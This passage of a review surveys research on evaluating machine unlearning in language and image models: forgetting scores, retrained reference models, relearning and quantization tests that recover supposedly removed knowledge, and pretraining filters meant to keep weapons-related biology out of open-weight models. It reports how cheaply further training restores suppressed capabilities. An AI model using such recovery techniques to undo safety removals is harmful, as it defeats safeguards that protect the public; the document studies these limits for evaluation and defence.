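Dorna and colleagues began with 60 versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about 1 billion parameters. Thirty had learned the facts covered by 400 questions about 20 TOFU authors, and the other thirty had not. To prevent a score from succeeding on wording alone, the researchers taught some of the first group with paraphrased answers or biographies, and trained some of the second group on wrong answers to the same questions or on biographies of celebrities. They also varied the length of training and the learning rate, which controls how strongly each update changes the parameters.

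A score's faithfulness is the probability that it is higher for a randomly chosen model with the knowledge than for a randomly chosen model without it. An uninformative score has a faithfulness of 0.5. Extraction strength reached 0.92, so it put about 830 of the 900 possible pairs in the right order.

The researchers then took about 400 models they had made with eight unlearning methods. For each score, they kept only the models that counted as having forgotten under that score and had lost no more than 20 per cent of their general usefulness. They tried to restore the knowledge in two ways.

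One was a relearning test, in which they trained each model on the 400 questions again for a single pass. A retrained model also improves when it sees the answers, so the test compares the two gains:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{gain of the retrained model}}{\text{gain of the unlearned model}},\ 1\right)$$

If the retrained model's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, R is 0.5. This suggests that the unlearned model still had some of the knowledge, which the score had not detected.

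The other was quantization, which rounds each parameter to save memory, here to four bits. Rounding adds no information about the authors. But some unlearning methods change the parameters so little that rounding can undo the change. The formula penalises a score that rises afterwards:

$$Q = \min\left(\frac{\text{score before quantization}}{\text{score after quantization}},\ 1\right)$$

A score's robustness is the harmonic mean of the two, 2RQ/(R + Q), which stays low if either is low. The results for six of the 12 scores were:

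| Score | Faithfulness | Quantization (Q) | Relearning (R) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Membership inference from loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

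The top scores for faithfulness are too close to rank. With 30 models in each group, a value of 0.92 would have a standard error of about 0.04 even if all the models were independent, and many of them share training data. The differences in robustness are larger. On average, the retrained model gained less than half as much from relearning as the models that the truth ratio classed as having forgotten did. The membership inference signal often roughly doubled after quantization alone. These figures are not strictly comparable, however, because each score was tested on a different set of models, those it had passed.

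The faithfulness test also has a gap that one would expect from the clinical evidence, because it covers a different class of intervention. None of its 60 models had gone through unlearning. They differ in what they learned, whereas an evaluator has to judge models that all learned the facts and then went through a procedure designed to lower the score. The robustness tests partly fill this gap because they use unlearned models, but a model may retain knowledge that neither quantization nor one pass of training brings out.

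### When a higher score is further from the ideal

Dorna and colleagues next used the best scores to compare unlearning methods. Their forgetting score is the harmonic mean of four measures, each subtracted from one: extraction strength, exact memorisation, the truth ratio and the probability of a paraphrased answer. Their privacy score measures how closely a model matches the retrained model under four membership inference attacks, and their utility score covers general knowledge and fluency.

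| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

The retrained model's training data excludes the 20 authors, yet its forgetting score is only 0.31. One reason is that a model can get many answers partly right without that data. For example, it can still begin an answer with "Ilva Marrent was born in", because most of those words come from the question, and it gives some probability to any plausible town.

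Gradient difference, which trains in reverse on the forget set and normally on the retain set, scores 0.97. This is a failure by the definition of unlearning, because the model has become far worse at these questions than one that never saw the answers. Its privacy score is near zero because the answers about the forgotten authors are now so improbable that an attacker can recognise them. Like lower blood pressure, less knowledge of the forget set is better only up to a point.

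A developer without a retrained model would not have the privacy score. When Dorna and colleagues ranked the methods on forgetting and utility alone, gradient difference came first with 0.87, while the retrained model would get about 0.47 by the same formula. The researchers had also chosen each method's settings using only the forgetting and utility scores, because the privacy score would not be available in practice. This may have pushed some methods past the ideal, and gradient difference might have done better with gentler settings.

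Khan and colleagues examined the overshoot more closely in models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Their retrained references, which repeated only a light fine-tuning stage, still answered 77 to 85 per cent of the forget questions correctly. The researchers then unlearned 234 models, using six methods at three learning rates. Among the 170 models that kept at least 70 per cent accuracy on the retain set, lower forget accuracy generally meant that a model's accuracy on the two sets was closer to the reference. Among the other 64, lower forget accuracy meant that it was further from the reference, with correlations between −0.88 and −0.99. On one benchmark, at the highest learning rate, ranking the six methods by forget accuracy gave exactly the opposite order to ranking them by distance from the reference. Some of the correlation is automatic because forget accuracy is part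 of that distance, but the reversal shows that choosing the method with the lowest forget accuracy can select the worst one.

The same experiments also revealed simpler faults. One benchmark had 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split would leave copies of about half the forget questions in the retain set. A lenient scoring rule accepted any reply containing the right letter. When the prompt omitted the answer options, this rule gave an untrained model 0.87 for the right letter and 0.84 for a wrong one. Two planted coding errors stopped a model from memorising the forget set at all, although training finished normally. In such cases, a low score after unlearning is little evidence of forgetting, because the model may never have had the knowledge or the score may be unable to measure it.

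### True deletions that go undetected

All these scores assume that removing an item leaves a trace that an evaluator can find. Luo, Yin and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (November 2026). They trained 502 image classifiers on photographs of pets and aircraft, including models retrained without one chosen photograph. They tried to distinguish these models from models that had seen the photograph, using membership inference. The test did better than chance on average, but it missed many deletions at the permitted rate of false alarms. Failed unlearning could not explain the misses, since the retrained models had never seen the deleted photographs.

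For 7.8 per cent of the photographs, the test succeeded only when it used more of the model's internal values. A classifier for 37 breeds of pet produces 512 values just before its answer, but the answer depends on only 36 directions among them. Using those 36 directions, the test missed the removal of one photograph of an English cocker spaniel. It detected the removal with 256 directions, raising two false alarms among 50 models that had seen the photograph, but with 384 or more, false alarms exceeded the 5 per cent limit. The test did not detect the removal of a photograph of an American bulldog with any number of directions. Each example rests on a single retrained model, so it does not show how reliably the result would repeat.

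Even a good test can miss a deletion. A model trained on about a hundred examples of one dog breed may turn out almost the same without one of them, in which case there was little influence to remove. The person who asked for the deletion has then lost little, but an auditor still can't tell whether the developer removed anything, because removing nothing would give the same result.

Luo and colleagues also proved a limit on how many different deletions one set of measurements can tell apart. Suppose an evaluator summarises the change in a model with d numbers, and each of n training items has its own detection score, a weighted sum of those numbers. The score for an item should be at least a when that item is deleted and no larger than b, in either direction, when any other item is. Let ρ = b/a, and let r be the rank of the summaries, meaning the number of independent directions in which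 they vary. Then

$$d \ge r \ge \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho^2}$$

The scores form a table with one row for each deletion and one column for each item. The diagonal entries must be large and all the others small. A few underlying numbers cannot produce a large table of that form. If ρ is zero, the evaluator needs as many numbers as there are items. If ρ is 0.1, telling 256 deletions apart takes at least 73 numbers. Even with a looser ρ of 0.25, three shared numbers, such as overall forget accuracy, retain accuracy and a membership score, cannot tell four deletions apart. For large n, this lower bound levels off near 1/ρ², but a second bound in the paper keeps growing with the logarithm of n.

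The bound is a minimum, so meeting it does not guarantee that the evaluator will detect anything. It also applies only to weighted sums of shared measurements. An evaluator who asks separate questions about each item adds new measurements with each item, and can draw on thousands of internal values in a large language model. The bound matters most to an evaluator who reduces a model to a few averages and expects to verify any deletion request with them.

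Luo and colleagues showed in a toy experiment how evidence can disappear in this way. They trained small models on 256 combinations of colour and shape, leaving out one combination each time, and drew 1,020 outputs from each model. They required a test to detect at least 90 per cent of the deletions of a combination, with a false alarm rate of at most 5 per cent for any other deletion. Counting combinations in the outputs met this standard for all 256, while counting colours and shapes separately in the same outputs met it for none.

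The researchers used the better test to compare approximate unlearning methods. The best method met the standard for 98 per cent of combinations when there were 16, but only 17 per cent when there were 256. Some methods made every combination look deleted because they had damaged the whole model. Five of 28 configurations eventually met the standard for all 256 combinations, but each needed 800 updates, as many as retraining from the start.

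Requests to delete several items are harder to verify, because a test may respond almost as strongly when the developer has deleted only some of them. In the toy task with 16 combinations, Luo and colleagues calculated the best possible score for detecting the deletion of a particular pair. When they compared this deletion only with deletions of entirely different pairs, the wrong deletion produced at most 14 per cent of the full response. When they also included pairs that shared one item with the target, the figure rose to 43 per cent. To verify the deletion of a thousand documents, evaluators therefore need to compare the model with others from which only some of the thousand are missing.

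### Matching answers and different internals

A deletion does not always show in a model's answers, so a failure to delete may not either. Researchers can look for such failures by comparing activations, the internal values that a model computes as it processes an input. Of Khan and colleagues' 170 models with good retain accuracy, 132 were closer to the retrained reference in accuracy than the original model was, but 159 were further from it in activations than the original was. However, each setting had only one reference, so the comparison does not show how far apart two retrained models would normally be.

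Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) supply that missing baseline in *Erased, but Not Gone*. They trained ten image classifiers without one of the ten classes in a standard image dataset, and compared them with models that had unlearned the class. They compared activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the pattern of similarities between images in one model's activations matches the pattern in another's. CKA runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for the same pattern.

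| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Membership attack success | CKA with retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.7% | 81.1% | 0.58 |
| Another retrained model | 0% | 26.3% | 0.80 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 40.2% | 0.52 |
| SSD | 0% | 4.9% | 0.60 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 4.2% | 0.09 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 11.0% | 0.63 |

Pairs of retrained models had a CKA between about 0.78 and 0.84 on the forgotten class. All seven methods tested fell outside this range, including the four in the table, which all had near-zero accuracy on the class. SCRUB's model was less like a retrained model than the original model was. In the membership column, SSD, Amnesiac and POUR-D again overshoot, with scores well below the retrained model's 26.3 per cent. The researchers studied image classifiers that forget a whole class, and found the same broad pattern on larger image collections and with another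 type of network.

Whether such differences matter depends on who can access the model's parameters. A classifier's last layer may not use all of the internal values, so two models can differ internally yet give identical outputs for every input. Someone who can only query the model would never notice, but someone who has downloaded it could use the information that remains, for instance by training the model further.

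Yong and colleagues tested this by having models relearn the forgotten class from only five images. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90 per cent accuracy on the class, after 44 to 48 passes through the images. SSD took 25 to 35 passes, and POUR-D took 15 or 16 in the two runs out of three that succeeded. Both stayed much more accurate on the other classes than the retrained models. SCRUB took only four or five passes but lost all its accuracy on the other classes.

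Amnesiac's activations were much less like those of retrained models than SSD's or POUR-D's were, but it failed to relearn the class in any of three runs. A model can differ from a retrained one because it has kept the old knowledge or because unlearning has damaged it, and CKA does not distinguish between these causes. An abnormal activation pattern is therefore good evidence that unlearning did not reproduce retraining, but much weaker evidence that the knowledge can be recovered.

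Better questions can also expose some hidden knowledge without access to the model's internals. Khan and colleagues trained models with the answer options in several different orders, so that they would learn the content of the answer rather than its letter. After unlearning, they took the science questions in the forget set that a model got wrong and reordered the options. The unlearned models answered 25 per cent of these questions correctly in every other order tested, compared with 6 per cent for the retrained model. On a second benchmark the figures were 9 and 7 per cent, so the effect was not general.

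### Scores that need no retrained model

A developer can calculate extraction strength from the unlearned model alone, but needs a retrained model to know which value to aim for. In *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a test that needs no retrained model because it uses other data for comparison. They reason that images used in training shaped the same parameters together, so the model's responses to them should be more closely related than its responses to new images.

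The evaluator splits a sample of the forget set into two random halves and records the model's activations for each. The evaluator calculates the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence that is close to zero for unrelated data, and repeats this for 200 random pairings of the halves. The same procedure is applied to two reference sets, one of images the model certainly trained on and one of images it never saw. Unlearning passes if the results for the forget set are closer to those for the unseen images.

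On a standard set of small images, the test classed 94 per cent of samples from the forget set as unseen when applied to retrained models, 83 per cent for a method that trains on random labels, and 4 per cent for a method called Unroll. A membership inference attack gave all three nearly the same result, about 0.3, so the new test showed a difference that the attack did not. But the test may have scored the random-label method too highly. Judged by accuracy, that model seems to have forgotten almost nothing, because it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the forget images, compared with 93.3 per cent for the retrained models.

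The test replaces the retrained model with several assumptions:

- Someone has kept images that the model certainly used and comparable images that it did not. Randomly chosen reference sets sometimes failed to show the expected difference.
- The forget set is large. The experiments used samples of 400 to 2,000 images, and results were often much worse with 400.
- The model responds differently to its training data. For one network, the test's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.69 after a tenth of training and 0.95 near the end. Language models read many documents only once or a few times, so the signal may be weak for them.
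- The change comes from unlearning. Zhang and colleagues accept that their test may also respond to general damage or forgetting.

The test may be measuring how tightly the model clusters its training images, rather than any dependence between the halves. Images are paired at random between the halves, so the spread of results over many pairings depends only on the activations within each half. Clustering could still be a useful signal, but damage to the model could change it too. The evidence for the test comes from retrained models, five for each combination of network and dataset. A developer who uses the test without retraining has to trust that what held for those small image classifiers holds for the new model.

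### From 1 billion parameters to larger models

Dorna and colleagues could train and unlearn more than 450 models because each was small. An experiment with the 1-billion-parameter model takes about 15 minutes and needs 20 gigabytes of graphics memory. Nobody could build a similar collection from a leading commercial model.

A testbed of this size is useful for ruling out scores. Its conditions are unusually favourable, since the researchers know exactly which models learned the facts, and the facts appear nowhere else. If a score often fails here, new evidence is needed before anyone relies on it for a larger model. The testbed also shows that overshoot happens, and a single clear example is enough to show that a higher forgetting score is not always better.

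The faithfulness test is much weaker evidence that a score will work elsewhere. All 60 models in the test share one base model and learned about the same invented authors in five or ten passes of fine-tuning. A commercial model may have learned a real fact during its main training, from many documents that also support other facts. In Yu and colleagues' experiments on the order of training, the same unlearning procedure had different effects on models with different histories. Dorna and colleagues say their findings need to be extended to more settings.

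*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026) extended this work with a similar test of 13 scores on models that handle both images and text, and its results partly matched those of the original test. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov score was the most faithful but less robust, much like the truth ratio in the original. But the most reliable score overall was BLEU, which counts short runs of words that two texts share. ROUGE, another word-overlap score, had been among the weaker ones in the text-only test. The models, questions and set of scores all differed between the two tests, so it is unclear which change made a word-overlap score rank first. Still, an evaluator could not have used the results from one setting to pick the best score for the other.

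The effect of model size is easier to study separately. Dorna and colleagues also released starting models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but tested the scores only at 1 billion. Repeating the test on the two larger models would show whether the scores keep their order as models grow. It would not give a developer the right target for a commercial model, because the value of 0.31 comes from one small model and 400 questions about invented people. A larger model that had never seen the answers might guess more of them, which would make its forgetting score even lower.

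## Retrained models built at small scale

Retraining a small model takes little enough compute that researchers can obtain the ideal reference and compare an altered model with it directly. Besides comparing the two models' answers, many run relearning tests, which measure how quickly each model learns the removed material under further training. Dorna and colleagues used these tests to check forgetting scores.

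### The same answers, but faster relearning

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that answers like a retrained one also lacks the knowledge it was meant to forget. They trained a language model of 100 million parameters on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and made the Korean text the forget set. They built the retrained model by training the same architecture from random parameters on the English half alone.

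Instead of using an ordinary unlearning method, they gave the bilingual model the best result that such a method could hope for. They trained it to reproduce the retrained model's probabilities for every possible next token, on both English and Korean text. This kind of copying has the name distillation. The researchers measured the remaining mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

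where p(v) is the probability that the retrained model gives to token v, and q(v) is the probability from the model that copies it. The divergence is zero only if all the probabilities agree, and here it fell close to zero. The bilingual model now predicted Korean about as badly as a model that had never seen it.

The researchers also trained a fresh network, with random parameters, to copy the same retrained model. They then trained all three models on Korean at a range of intensities and compared the best result for each. The bilingual model regained Korean much faster than the other two, which learned it at about the same rate.

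The result would be much harder to interpret without the fresh network, because copying might leave any model easy to teach, or a model might benefit from reading Korean text while it copies. The fresh network had the same teacher and read the same Korean text, so the parameters that each copy started with probably caused the difference. In Prentice's terms, the surrogate is agreement with the retrained model's outputs, which was nearly the same for both copies. Unit-level surrogacy fails because the target outcome, how much Korean a little further training could bring back, still depended on how the researchers had made the copy.

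This result does not undermine the formal definition of unlearning, because the definition compares distributions of models rather than their answers. The set A in that definition can be the set of all models that learn Korean within a given amount of training, which includes the altered bilingual model but not a retrained one. Like other hidden differences, this one matters mainly once a developer has published the parameters.

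Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with arithmetic. A model of 300 million parameters learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division from equations and short word problems, mixed with ordinary English text. Multiplication and division formed the forget set, and the retrained model was trained on more English in their place. Again, the original model learned the forgotten operations quickly after copying the retrained model almost perfectly, and a fresh copy did not. The two experiments differ in subject and model size, so their shared result is less likely to be an accident of one setting. Both forget sets were large, though, with Korean making up half of the bilingual model's training data. A model that has to forget a few hundred documents may have much less left to recover.

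Ordinary unlearning methods rarely match a retrained model's answers this closely, and the models they produce also seem to differ from it internally. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes a test that blends the parameters of an unlearned model and a retrained one in different proportions. If the two work the same way, the blends should perform about as well as the originals. For most methods, performance on the forget set did not change smoothly from one model to the other, even when both were equally useful on other tasks. This is weak evidence on its own, because two networks trained separately on the same data can also blend badly.

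### Copying into a new network

The fresh network in the Korean experiment also suggests a way to unlearn more thoroughly. A developer normally has no retrained model to copy, so Lee and colleagues trained a new network to imitate a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning. With each of three unlearning methods, the new network relearned the forgotten material more slowly than the model it imitated, and in some cases almost as slowly as a retrained model. The result was weakest when the imitated model had already lost much of its ability to add and subtract.

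Training a new network costs about as much as retraining, so the researchers also tried a compromise. They damaged the unlearned model's parameters with random noise N and then repaired it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

A larger α destroys more of the old parameters, so the model resists relearning better but takes more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched a retrained model's resistance with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, while retraining requires labels for all of it.

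The method did less well on a model that the researchers had not trained themselves. They used it to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The model relearned this knowledge more slowly, but it scored about 5 per cent lower on a test of general knowledge, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the model was originally trained on. A developer with more text and computing power might do better, but the experiment does not show that.

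### Models that never saw the biology text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built reference models about 70 times the size of the bilingual model to find out whether a developer could publish a model's parameters without also giving out knowledge useful for biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter on the training text. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a list, which removed about 8 per cent of documents from the main stage of training and 9 per cent from the final stage. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation.

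The researchers measured the remaining knowledge with questions about weapons-related biology that is harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and their general knowledge did not suffer. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant science, more than ten times as much as models whose knowledge the researchers had suppressed after training withstood.

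Because further training on the removed material teaches the answers, O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on unrelated Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change, but in the models with suppressed knowledge, the suppression quickly wore off. The Wikipedia text was not chosen to teach that biology, so those models had probably kept the knowledge. Unchanged scores after unrelated training are better evidence that knowledge is absent than slow relearning is, and the test requires no dangerous material.

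Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier safeguards, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run would cost only about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computation is a weak barrier and argue that good training material may be a stronger one. The harmless dataset and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material might be harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues do not settle how much dangerous material someone would need.

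The filtered models had another weakness, which perfect filtering would not fix: they could use facts they had never learned if those facts appeared in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. With the summary, the filtered models answered well because they had learned to read and reason about scientific text, a skill that retraining, as defined, would not remove. Suppression after training blocked this use of the prompt, so the two safeguards complement each other, but every combination failed when the researchers also trained the model further.

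O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. This is a fair reply when the person needs a single fact from a single summary, but it is less convincing if the model can combine many long documents faster or better than the person could.

### Filtering as neither a guarantee nor a limit

How much a filter removes depends on whether it works on whole documents or individual tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares the two. A document about something else can still teach a skill. For example, OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some French from short quotations in English pages. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. With document filtering, the largest model predicted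 medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. With token filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth. Because the two filters remove different data, each model is a faithful retrained reference for a different forget set.

The advantage over unlearning also varied. In the largest models, restoring normal performance on medical text took 13 times as much training after token removal as after ordinary unlearning. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much, far less than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The studies differ in subject, model size and unlearning method, and one measured how well models predicted text while the other measured how well they answered questions. Evidently, a figure for resistance to relearning from one study does not carry over to another.

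Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that predict missing parts of proteins instead of words. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered versions improved 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations on viral proteins (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 60), but 99 per cent as much on other proteins. However, in the largest model, one family of viruses accounted for about 78 per cent of the lost ability to predict viral sequences.

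Further training on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, for at most about $80. This retraining took under half a per cent of the computation used to train the largest model, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Restoring a larger protein model took a larger share of its original training, whereas Rathi and Radford found that the share shrank as language models grew. Trends in small models are therefore a poor guide to whether filtering will protect a much larger one.

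If a filtered model were the upper limit of resistance, nothing could be harder to teach medicine than a model that had never read about it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, showed that this is wrong. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and then used some of them for occasional steps of reversed training, spread through the whole of the model's original training. They measured how much medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The results for models with about 1 billion parameters were:

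| Method | Rise in loss on medical questions before further training | Medical text needed (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 4.09 | 2.09 |

Suppression during training multiplied the amount of text needed for retraining by about 20, but by only three in the smallest models. The RMU model began with the highest loss on medical questions, so an evaluator who ranked the models by their answers would have put it first. It still needed only 1.5 times as much text as the filtered model, so a worse starting point does not explain the increase from suppression.

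But every model recovered within the budgets tested. The 2.09 million tokens are 0.01 per cent of the model's original training data, and the researchers trained each model only once. Glarou and Jaggi also used medicine as a harmless substitute, so the results may not hold for dangerous knowledge.

The suppressed model is harder to teach than a model that never saw the documents. By the definition of unlearning, it has overshot, as the gradient difference models did in the tests of forgetting scores. That is an error for a developer who has to honour a deletion request, but a developer who wants a published model to be hard to misuse may prefer the suppressed model to the retrained one.

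### Relearning speed as a surrogate

These studies treat slow relearning as a sign that knowledge is absent, so relearning speed is also a surrogate. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that a model can lack knowledge and still relearn it quickly. One of their examples is a model that multiplies its input by two parameters, a and b. The model always outputs zero when a = 0 and b = 1, and also when a = b = 0, so in both cases its output reveals nothing about its input. Suppose someone then trains the model to return its input unchanged. If it starts from a = 0 and b = 1, one training step can set a to 1, which makes the model perfect. Training makes no progress from a = b = 0, because a small change to either parameter alone leaves the output at zero.

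Rewriting a large network's parameters can also change how it responds to training without changing its answers. Rosati and colleagues did this to two of the *Deep Ignorance* models and trained them briefly on biology questions. In their original form, the filtered model reached 59 per cent accuracy on those questions and the unfiltered model 69 per cent. After rewriting, the filtered model also reached 69 per cent. Another rewriting made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered model had in its original form.

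Rosati and colleagues' conclusion that the resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* was an artefact of how the parameters were written seems too strong. On new questions, the rewritten filtered model scored 54 per cent and the unfiltered model 60, although with three runs of each this gap could be chance. The experiment also compared a filtered model rewritten to learn faster with an unfiltered model in its original form, which might have a faster form too. And the training lasted about 300 steps, not 10,000. But the experiment does show that a difference in relearning speed does not by itself measure how much knowledge a filter removed.

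This also weakens one reading of the Korean experiment. Fast relearning may mean that Korean survived in the bilingual model's parameters, or only that those parameters were a good starting point for learning it again. The difference matters to an auditor who has to decide whether the developer deleted the data, but it may not matter to a developer worried about misuse, because the user ends up with the same model either way.

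### One deletion and four training orders

The order of training can also hide the influence of data without removing it. In a simplified version of another example from Rosati and colleagues, a model is a single number that starts at zero. One training step moves it a tenth of the way towards +1 or −1, depending on a secret, and then fifty more steps each move it a tenth of the remaining distance back towards zero. It ends only about 0.0005 from where it started, but its sign still reveals the secret.

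Yu and colleagues, whose experiments on training order raised doubts about low-compute unlearning, also proved a theorem about ridge regression. In their version, a linear model fits each new dataset while a penalty discourages its parameters from moving far from their previous values. The model has more parameters than it needs, so different settings can fit the same data. Two copies train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, and then both unlearn the same forget set by reversed training. Let d_t be the average squared difference between their predictions on test data after t steps of unlearning. Once t is large enough,

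$$d_t \ge C\,(1+\rho)^{2t}$$

where C and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data, the size of the steps and the initial difference between the copies. The gap therefore grows exponentially. If ρ is 0.1, each further fifty steps multiply the lower bound by about 14,000.

Reversed training causes this growth because it pushes a prediction away from the correct answer in proportion to its current error. Suppose the correct answer is 10, and the two copies predict 10.1 and 9.9. If each step increases the error by 10 per cent, after fifty steps they predict about 21.7 and −1.7. If both copies were within an average squared distance ε of the same retrained model, the average squared distance between them would be at most 4ε, so once it exceeds 4ε, at least one copy must be more than ε from that model.

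The theorem assumes one retrained model for both copies, although retraining in two different orders could produce two references. The experiments on language models avoid this problem, because only the polite refusals changed position. The other three stages taught the model to follow instructions, facts about TOFU's fictitious authors, and school mathematics. The table shows how far the average log probability of a refusal fell after one pass of reversed training on the refusals:

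| Position of the refusals in training | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 | −0.9 |

The columns are not comparable because the largest model was trained with smaller steps. Within each column, the same procedure had very different effects, and in one case it made refusals slightly more likely. Forgetting was slowest when the refusals came last in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method. The side effects also varied. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the log probability of correct answers about the fictitious authors, which should have stayed close to its old value, shifted by 2.5, 1.1, 3.1 and 0.7 in the four orders.

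A method that uses only the forget set has no information about training order and can't adjust for it, so it can't reliably reach the shared target from all four starting points. Running it for fewer steps doesn't help, because the versions diverged almost immediately.

Training order also affected what the models forgot. Yu and colleagues taught six copies of a 3-billion-parameter model two wordings of a harmful reply to each of 40 prompts, plus a refusal, using a different order for each copy. They then made each copy unlearn one wording. In four copies, only that wording became less likely, but in the other two, the alternative wording did too. All six would have passed a test that checked only for the unlearned wording.

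Yu and colleagues summarise the problem as a choice. An unlearning method can match the retrained model, use only the forget set, or work without knowing the training history, but it cannot do all three. They exclude several kinds of method from this claim:

- Methods that use the retain set, including gradient difference and Lee and colleagues' distillation.
- Training procedures that prepare for later deletions, for example by keeping parts of the data in separate models.
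- Methods with a mathematical guarantee, which typically need more information about the data or the model.

The theorem covers only reversed training of linear models. The evidence for language models, and for other methods that use only the forget set, comes from the experiments.

### Data influence and safety

A retrained model is the right reference for the influence of data, because that influence is defined as the difference the data made to training. The evaluator still has to decide whether the forget set consists of documents or tokens and how to order the remaining stages, since the reference depends on both choices. Retrained models also vary by chance, and the same problem arises when researchers estimate the influence of single documents.

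Absence of knowledge is a different outcome, as the example of the deleted circles showed. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) defines the "deletion floor" as the average error of retrained models on a deleted record. In the paper's synthetic data, records belonged to families of similar items. The retrained model's typical squared error on a deleted record was 0.33 times the original model's usual test error when no other member of its family remained, and 0.04 times when one did.

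Polat and colleagues also calculated how far requiring a model to fail on deleted data conflicts with the definition of unlearning. Suppose errors run from 0 to 1, and retrained models have an average error of 0.1 on a deleted record. If a policy requires an average error of at least 0.5, then with δ = 0 a method can satisfy it only if ε is at least log 5, or about 1.6. With a guarantee that loose, a model could reveal a secret five times as often as a retrained one. A developer who wants the model to fail on the record therefore has to accept that it won't closely match a retrained model.

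For safety, the retrained model is itself a surrogate. The hope is that a model trained without certain documents will be less useful to someone who wants to cause harm. Whether it is depends on what else the model learned, what the user can supply and how much further training the user can do. It also depends on the kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge because it comes from a small share of documents. Filtering seems to work less well for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up without specific facts. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour.

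The kind of filter can also affect how well a developer can control the model afterwards. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models, which had lost medical knowledge, to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. After token removal, the model refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. After document filtering, it refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

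To show that retraining is a good surrogate for safety, researchers would have to measure what people could do with each of many filtered models. These studies instead measured how well models predicted text, answered questions or relearned what they had lost.

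## Influence estimates in place of removing data and retraining

Researchers who filter training data start with a set of documents and look for its effect on the model. Developers often start with a bad behavior instead, such as the model helping with a request it should refuse, and want to know which training examples caused it.

The ideal test is leave-one-out retraining. The developer removes one training example, retrains the model from scratch, checks whether the behaviour has changed, and repeats this for every other example. With a million examples, that takes a million training runs. An influence function, a statistical tool from the 1970s, replaces these runs with a calculation on the already trained model.

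### A derivative in place of a deletion

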